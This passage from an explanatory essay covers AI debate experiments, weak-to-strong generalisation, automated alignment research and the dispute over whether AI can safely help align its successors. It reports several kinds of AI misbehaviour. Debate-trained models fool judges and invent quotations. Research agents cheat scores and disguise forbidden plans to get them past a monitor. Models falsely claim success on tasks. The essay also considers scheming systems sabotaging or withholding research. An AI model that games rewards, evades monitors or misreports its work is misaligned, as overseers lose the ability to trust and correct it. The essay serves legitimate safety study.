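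Debate raised the participants' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Debate was a real improvement for people who started out misinformed, but it left them only 7.6 points above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's judgements and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate did not significantly improve accuracy.

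Language models gained less from debate than people did. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Most other models did not change significantly. The comparison with people is uneven, because the larger models already answered most questions correctly before the debate and had less room to improve. When Carro and colleagues instructed models to start with a false belief, debate corrected some of them, but even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which improved the most, reached only 20.2 per cent.

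### Training with a critic

The original proposal was to use debate in training, where a system has many chances to learn what persuades the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

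Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell, and it began to insert comments that imitated the judge's voice. By 60 per cent of the way through training, it did this in almost every solution. When the same model also played a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 without it, compared with 77.3 for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The critic's two-point gain is small, but accuracy with the critic also didn't fall after its peak. This matters more, because operators who don't know the answers can't tell when to stop training.

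The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and bluffed, though giving the other side a rebuttal helped.

In a separate test, they trained the critic to persuade the judge of the truth. The critic improved only slowly, although the model could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. With a weak judge, a system that recognises a lie may therefore struggle to refute it. Kenton and colleagues also don't know whether their results would carry over to questions without a clear correct answer.

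A debate can do harm even when it produces a correct verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can mislead people by how it presents true evidence. The council might correctly decide that the flood wall will hold, but come away with a false impression of the alternatives because of the facts the winning system emphasised.

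## Asking AI to do alignment research

Operators could use debate, or any other way of checking answers, on questions about medicines or flood walls. But the problem they most want solved may be how to make the next, more capable AI system safe. Researchers call this work alignment because it aims to make AI systems do what people want. It may also be the hardest problem for operators to check answers to, since they may discover a mistake only after they have deployed a dangerous system.

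Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested in 2012 that operators could ask an oracle to design a safe AI that was simple enough for people to check. But this only works if a simple design exists. Today's language models consist of billions of numbers learned in training, and nobody can read a model's aims from those numbers.

*Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced OpenAI's plan to build an automated researcher roughly as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to multiply its work. The company committed 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then and gave the team four years. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said the last step would be to ask the automated researcher to work out how to align superintelligence.

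The plan's main attraction is that an AI with the ability of a human researcher should be easier to make safe than a superintelligence. OpenAI wanted to use other AI systems to help people judge work that was too difficult to judge alone. It would search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model. The team would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to find out whether its tests caught them. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders left, but other developers pursued the idea.

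### Weak teachers and strong students

People who train a superintelligence will be marking the work of a student who is better than they are. In December 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem with a small language model as the teacher and a large one as the student. Their method, weak-to-strong generalisation, has three steps:

1. Train the small model on correct answers to some task and measure its score.
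2. Let the small model label new examples, mistakes included, and train the large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the highest score it could reach.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula for the result, which Burns and colleagues called the performance gap recovered. Suppose the small model scores 60, the large model trained on its labels scores 72, and the large model's ceiling is 80. The share of the gap recovered is

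(72 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.6

or 60 per cent. A student that copied every label, including the wrong ones, would score 60 and recover nothing. The student can beat its teacher because it has already learned much of what it needs from its earlier training, and the labels mainly show it which task to do.

OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) reported that a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 could get GPT-4 to perform almost as well as GPT-3.5. On language tasks, training the stronger model only on the weaker model's labels typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two. Results improved on most datasets when the training also rewarded the stronger model for confidence in its own predictions. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested several such changes, and only this one showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

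The student can also learn to imitate its teacher's mistakes, a problem the original paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), examined separately. And the formula needs the ceiling of 80, which researchers can measure only if they have the correct answers. With a real superintelligence, they wouldn't know the ceiling or how far below it the student had stopped.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment in which the company gave this research problem to Claude. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 per cent of the gap in five days, for $18,000. Human researchers had recovered 23 per cent in seven days. On the scale above, 97 per cent corresponds to a student that scores 79.4, and 23 per cent to one that scores 64.6. The difference is large, but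 the agents were improving a single number that a computer could calculate.

### Ten failures that have a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended the approach in August to ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of keeping to the truth |
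| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it internally represents as false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
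| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measured target instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, picked a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator. After reading the other agents' results, it tried again, and it could repeat this cycle for up to 48 hours. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from Claude or any other stronger model, and a monitor read their code to enforce this.

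Each failure had three to five public tests, and the score on each test was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the training covered. If a model answered honestly in 40 per cent of cases before training and 70 per cent afterwards, it had closed half the gap:

(70 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40) = 0.5

Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three tests has an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4 (the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1). If a method makes no improvement on one test, its combined score is zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, because a model that refused every request would resist all jailbreaks but be useless.

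Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models nearly always did better than the originals. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The variety of tests seems to have mattered, because agents that optimised for only one test found methods that didn't generalise.

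Most of the methods were refinements of published ones. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of them involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique that builds on earlier work. Searching among known ideas like this is still useful for finding out which version works.

The agents sometimes cheated, as automatic searches often do when they can exploit a score. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Other agents made training data that imitated a test, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods that the study reports came from this cheating. But the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so the count includes only the cheating that Claude recognised in copies of itself.

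TechCrunch's *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026) gave the paper's title as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The current title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which is fairer because an agent can't improve a score for a failure that nobody has noticed or that is too rare to measure.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

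Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people for seven of the ten failures. All 28 had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and tested. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

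On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85 per cent of the gap, while proposals from six human researchers closed an average of 20 per cent. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller lead.

Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. Claude could revise its ideas after seeing the result of each attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, but a researcher who learned that an idea had damaged a model's mathematical ability might have fixed it in an afternoon.

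Claude's figure is also the best score among about 150 methods, so luck inflates it. If 150 methods were equally good, and random error typically moved each score by 3 points, the one with the best score would appear about 8 points better than it was.

Chen and colleagues say the result supports a division of labour in which people choose the tests, AI agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. The team also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so people contributed little to this kind of search beyond deciding what to measure.

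A last experiment came closest to OpenAI's old plan, because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same kind of simulated conversation that produced the final score, whereas the main study had used those conversations as an independent test. The two models are also close in general ability, so the experiment gives little evidence about how well a model could improve a much stronger one.

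### Two questions that have no score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table have changed so much that a model's predictions may no longer hold. An agent had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's work.

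The reviewers rejected both results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, although most of the study's collaborators had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The agents failed at choosing what to investigate and judging when they had found an answer. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting the change, saw them fail and concluded that no such method would work. Reviewer Viet Nguyen called this "proof by example".

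AI reviewers had found many of the same faults during the work. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. This might mean that AI systems can already judge research better than they can produce it. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

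Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the results, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced nearly all the same failures in a further run. Newer models may still do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

Since Claude Opus 4.8 did the research in both studies, the difference in outcome probably comes from the tasks. In Anthropic's study, an agent could learn within about an hour whether an idea had worked. On the two open questions, it had to decide what would count as progress, and aligning a superintelligence is likely to involve many such questions.

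### Tests on systems too weak to be dangerous

The argument against relying on automated alignment research has these premises:

1. Researchers can show that a method works only on systems too weak to be dangerous.
2. Errors in the research may go unnoticed.
3. Each AI system would help to certify its successor, whether or not it deserves that trust.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) concludes that people could become confident that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI tried to deceive them. The four researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute.

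They accept that researchers can test methods on today's models, whose misbehaviour is often easy to spot. But nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take over by giving it the chance. Researchers must rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply. The small models in Anthropic's study, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters each, are far less capable than the systems people worry about.

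In April 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had answered a version of this objection in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He argued that experiments often support predictions about cases that nobody has tried. He can be confident, for example, that his friend Bob wouldn't stab him if handed a butcher knife, even though he has never handed Bob one. Researchers can also practise such predictions by training a model on easy problems and seeing how it behaves on harder ones that they can still check. They can then use the results to estimate its behaviour on problems they can't check.

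The reply shows that some prediction is possible even without the missing test. But confidence in Bob comes from long experience with people, including people with knives, and nobody has comparable experience with superintelligent machines. A system could also behave well on the easier problems only because it recognises them as tests.

### Errors that nobody notices

It is much easier to run a program to see whether it works than to judge whether an honesty test measures honesty, or whether twenty experiments together show that a system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues point out that human experts are often wrong about such questions too. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that an ether carried light waves, until experiments and a new theory led them to abandon the idea. In alignment, researchers might discover a mistake only after a dangerous system has been released.

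Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot than errors in human research. If developers train a system on human approval, the mistakes that survive will tend to be those that people miss. Some will also be unlike human mistakes. For example, an AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model being tested that it is in a test. Current models also misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures showing that on impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples.

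Correct research can mislead as well. Suppose there are even odds that a new system is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues aims of its own. Ten papers each halve those odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose that all ten rely on one assumption about how models work, which has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and that they show nothing if it is. The probability is then

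0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 5 per cent

which is about 50 times as high, although nobody made a mistake in any of the papers. Copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions. Debate may not solve this, according to Bowkis and colleagues, because it breaks a claim into parts without a good way of recombining uncertain parts that depend on one another. Geoffrey Irving, who helped to invent debate as a safety method, is one of the four.

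Carlsmith's main reply is that people can check a large part of alignment research the way they check other science. He distinguishes work that improves a number, work that makes claims an experiment or proof can test, and conceptual work that people can only evaluate by thinking and arguing about it. Much alignment research tests claims by experiment. Researchers can train a model on insecure code, for instance, and see whether it starts to misbehave elsewhere. Experiments on AI models are fast and easy to repeat, and physics and biology have made steady progress with slower ones.

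The study by Kirgis and colleagues gives this weak support. The reviewers had no automatic score, but they recognised poor research and could explain what was wrong with it. However, both papers were obviously bad, while Bowkis and colleagues worry about errors in papers that look good. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions.

Carlsmith agrees that conceptual work is harder to check, and proposes using automated experiments to improve the checking. Researchers could plant mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which methods help people find them. They could also withhold recent results in string theory from an AI's training, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. If a method works in tests like these, where the answer is known, researchers have some reason to trust it on open questions.

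Carlsmith also concedes that even the case for trusting a human-level AI researcher is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine varied evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues identify this step as important and hard to check. They therefore disagree with Carlsmith less about which work is hard to check than about whether people can do enough of it themselves before they need an AI's help. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they can, but neither of the 2026 studies tested this.

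### A system that vouches for its successor

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which people first establish that one AI system isn't scheming. That system then helps gather evidence about the next, which does the same for the one after it. If each assessment has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous system, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in ten generations is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. After the first error, the system producing the evidence may be trying to make the next assessment wrong.

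A scheming system could sabotage the research or withhold its best ideas. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who hides bugs on purpose, and a review designed to catch innocent mistakes may miss them. He also quotes an objection from Yudkowsky, who said people had argued for ten years over whether he or Paul Christiano was right about alignment. Yudkowsky doubted that people who couldn't settle a dispute between two honest humans could verify the work of an alien mind that might be lying.

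The first automated researchers only need to match the best human experts, so they don't have to be superintelligent. Carlsmith thinks that systems at that level may not scheme at all. A system that runs short experiments has no obvious need for long-term aims of its own. He thought the models of early 2025 were quite unlikely to be scheming, but that judgement has to be made again for every new generation.

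Carlsmith also argues that people may not have time to do the work themselves. If AI systems speed up the development of more powerful AI while safety research continues at a human pace, the research will fall behind. This is a strong reason to automate as much safety research as people can check, but it doesn't make the rest easier to check. Carlsmith wants developers to slow down in any case, to leave more time for safety research.

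If the available systems turned out to be schemers, operators could still try to get useful work from them. They would have to confine the systems, accept only results they could test very thoroughly, and use those results mainly to learn how to detect and prevent scheming. Experimental work would suit this approach better than conceptual work. Carlsmith calls the idea scary and says the first response should be to look for a different plan, such as holding back the development of more capable systems.
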